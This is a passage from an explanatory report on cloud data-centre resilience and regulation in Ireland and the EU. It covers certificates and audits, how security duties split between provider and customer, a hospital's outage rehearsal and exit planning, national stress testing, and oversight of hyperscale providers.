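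Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would consider the bill again on 7 December. Britain therefore still had no binding resilience rules for data centres more than two years after the designation. Even if the bill passes, much of the detail will come in later regulations.

### What certificates and audits show

Most customers never inspect a data centre. They rely on documents, which cover less than many buyers assume.

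| Evidence | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working process for managing security risks | Sites and services outside the certificate's scope; whether a defence would stop a particular attack |
| Independent audit report, such as SOC 2 | Whether chosen controls worked, usually over 6 to 12 months | Controls outside the audit; tasks left to the customer; often the provider's own suppliers |
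| Planned EU cloud certificate | Whether a cloud service meets common European security requirements | Everything for now, since no provider can obtain one |
| CyFun | Whether an organisation has the security measures that suit its level of risk | The inside of its cloud provider; dependencies it shares with others |

AWS has held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate since 2010, but it still had an outage in October 2025. The cause was a rare clash between automated programs rather than a missing policy. The certificate was accurate, because it does not guarantee that software is free of such faults.

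Audit reports are more detailed, but auditors check only samples. If an auditor examines 25 of the 10,000 changes a provider made to staff access and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, or about 1,100 faulty changes. A customer should also read the section listing the tasks the provider expects customers to do, because the auditor's conclusion assumes customers do them.

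The EU cloud certificate has stalled because governments disagree over whether its highest level should require protection from foreign law. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. France and its allies wanted the requirement, while Ireland, the Netherlands and others objected that it would exclude American companies. ENISA removed it from a later draft, but governments still could not agree.

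In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 law that governs such certificates. Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have 12 months to draft a scheme. Separate rules would deal with risky foreign suppliers, which might let the cloud certificate go ahead as a purely technical certificate. The proposal would also change NIS2 to give ENISA a larger role in supervising companies that operate across borders. It needs approval from Parliament and the Council.

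CyFun, which Belgium's cyber security centre developed, applies to cloud customers. It sets measures at several levels, so a small clinic has to do less than a national grid operator. The NCSC wants to make it Ireland's national certification scheme. A hospital that had documented and accepted the risk of its cloud region failing could pass at the highest level and still lose every system in such a failure.

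### What the provider does and what the customer does

The split of duties depends on what the customer buys. If the water works rents bare machines for its dosing adviser, the provider secures the buildings, hardware and control plane, and the works must secure the operating system, model, data and accounts. If a hospital buys finished software for patient records, the supplier does most of this work, but the hospital still decides who may log in. In both cases, the customer must keep its essential service running when the cloud is down.

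Attackers often exploit weaknesses in the part of security that customers manage. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company. Investigators notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, and found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The compromised accounts did not require a second proof of identity, which Snowflake had left customers to switch on. An audit of Snowflake's data centres would not have revealed this weakness.

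Contracts do little to shift the cost of an outage onto the provider. Suppose a hospital pays €20,000 a month, and the provider refunds 30% of the bill if availability falls below 99%. An outage of 14 and a half hours in a 31-day month reduces availability to 98.1%, so the hospital receives €6,000, far less than a single day of cancelled operations would cost it.

NIS2 also applies to large hospitals, which must consider the weaknesses of each "direct" supplier. But a hospital may depend most on its supplier's supplier.

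### How a hospital can prepare

Suppose a hospital wants to know what would happen if it lost the cloud region in Dublin. It lists its services, asks each supplier where the software runs and how staff log in, and traces every answer to a place and a company.

Doctors and nurses then decide how long they could safely manage without each service. They, rather than the IT department, should set this limit because it depends on when patients would come to harm. A nurse who is about to give penicillin needs to know about allergies within the hour. An AI system that sorts scans by urgency can be unavailable for days if there are enough radiologists to sort them.

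The hospital rehearses on a quiet Sunday, with extra staff on the wards and a senior doctor who can stop the exercise. At seven in the morning, an engineer blocks all traffic between the hospital and the provider. The figures below are invented.

| Service | Where it runs | Longest safe outage | Time to restore in the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and allergies | Dublin cloud region | 1 hour | 4 hours, from a backup in Stockholm |
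| Laboratory results | A server in the hospital | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Recent scans | Dublin, with copies in the hospital | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Appointments | A software company that rents machines in Dublin | 1 day | 10 hours |
| AI sorting of scans | Dublin cloud region | 3 days | Not restored; radiologists sorted them |

The loss of the laboratory system is a surprise, because its server is in the basement and still works, but staff log in to it through the cloud. The hospital creates emergency accounts that work locally and puts a read-only copy of the medicines list, updated every 15 minutes, on a laptop in every ward. In the next rehearsal, the laboratory system and the medicines list are both back within ten minutes.

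The backup in Stockholm has another weakness. The hospital makes it every night, so a failure in the evening would lose most of a day's entries. Staff could re-enter only those that had also been written on paper.

The hospital also needs a plan for leaving its provider permanently, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain had to, because rehearsing a short outage does not prepare it for that. An exit plan names a replacement provider, the format the data will arrive in, and the people who will rebuild the connections between systems, and it needs a realistic timetable. Copying 400 terabytes of scans over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes 37 days, even if the line is never idle. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, normally with a 30-day transition period, so this hospital would have to ask for an extension or rent a faster line. If the cloud region has been destroyed,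 the hospital will have only the data it had already copied elsewhere.

### What a national stress test would add

The NCSC recommended in 2025 that Ireland use "stress testing as part of NIS2 compliance processes to address concentration and systemic risk". Such a test would simulate many organisations losing the same provider at the same time, whereas a hospital that rehearses an outage on its own assumes everyone else is working normally.

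Suppose 20 hospitals have each shown that they can recover in two days with the help of six engineers from an outside firm. They have all hired the same firm, which has 30 engineers and so can help only five hospitals at a time. If all 20 needed help at once, the last five would take eight days to recover. No hospital could have discovered this by rehearsing alone, because each plan works when only one hospital needs help.

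To find such conflicts, the NCSC and the sector authorities could collect dependency maps in a common format, like DORA's registers. They would choose a scenario, such as three days without the Dublin region, and ask each organisation what would stop and what help it would need. Then they would add up the demands on shared engineers, spare computing capacity, ambulances and diesel, and tell each organisation how much of that help it would receive. A second round would show which services would fail as a result.

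In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyber attack that had damaged the databases of their main systems, and it required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery exercise. This tested each bank's own recovery, but a test of concentration would also have to simulate the failure of shared suppliers.

An Irish test would also miss most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries. Ireland could not order a Polish hospital to take part. One way to include such hospitals would be through the EU governments' cyber security group, which can carry out joint assessments of critical supply chains under NIS2. A complete map of which hospitals depend on which data centres would be valuable to an attacker, so the authorities would have to publish only the general results and keep the rest confidential.

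### Whether anyone can audit a hyperscaler

Many people in the industry doubt that customers or small countries can meaningfully supervise a hyperscaler. A hospital cannot send an inspector into a data centre, and even if it could, the inspector would learn little from rows of locked cabinets. The software changes many times a day, so an audit is soon out of date. A national agency with 70 staff faces a company with thousands of security engineers, who know the system and choose which documents to show.

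Customers can partly overcome this by working together. A group of European banks and insurers has jointly audited large cloud providers for several years, sharing the cost and the specialists. Irish hospitals could do the same through the health service, which has more bargaining power than any one of them. Customers can also test the effects of a failure without understanding its causes, as the hospital did in its Sunday exercise, which needed no permission from the provider.

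A small state has more legal power than a customer. Under NIS2 it can make the provider pay for an independent audit, so it needs only enough experts to set the questions and challenge the answers. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) describes a bolder approach in Singapore, which has only slightly more people than Ireland. About two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need a licence, and the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in the country. Parliament passed the law only in October 2026, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

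These replies are convincing about skills and cost, but less so about independence. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to please it, so the authority should choose the auditor even when the provider pays. Ireland has a conflict of interest too, because a few American multinationals pay a large share of its corporation tax. It could reduce this problem by opening its inspections to inspectors from countries whose hospitals use the Dublin regions. That would also give the NCSC and ComReg expertise they could not easily hire.
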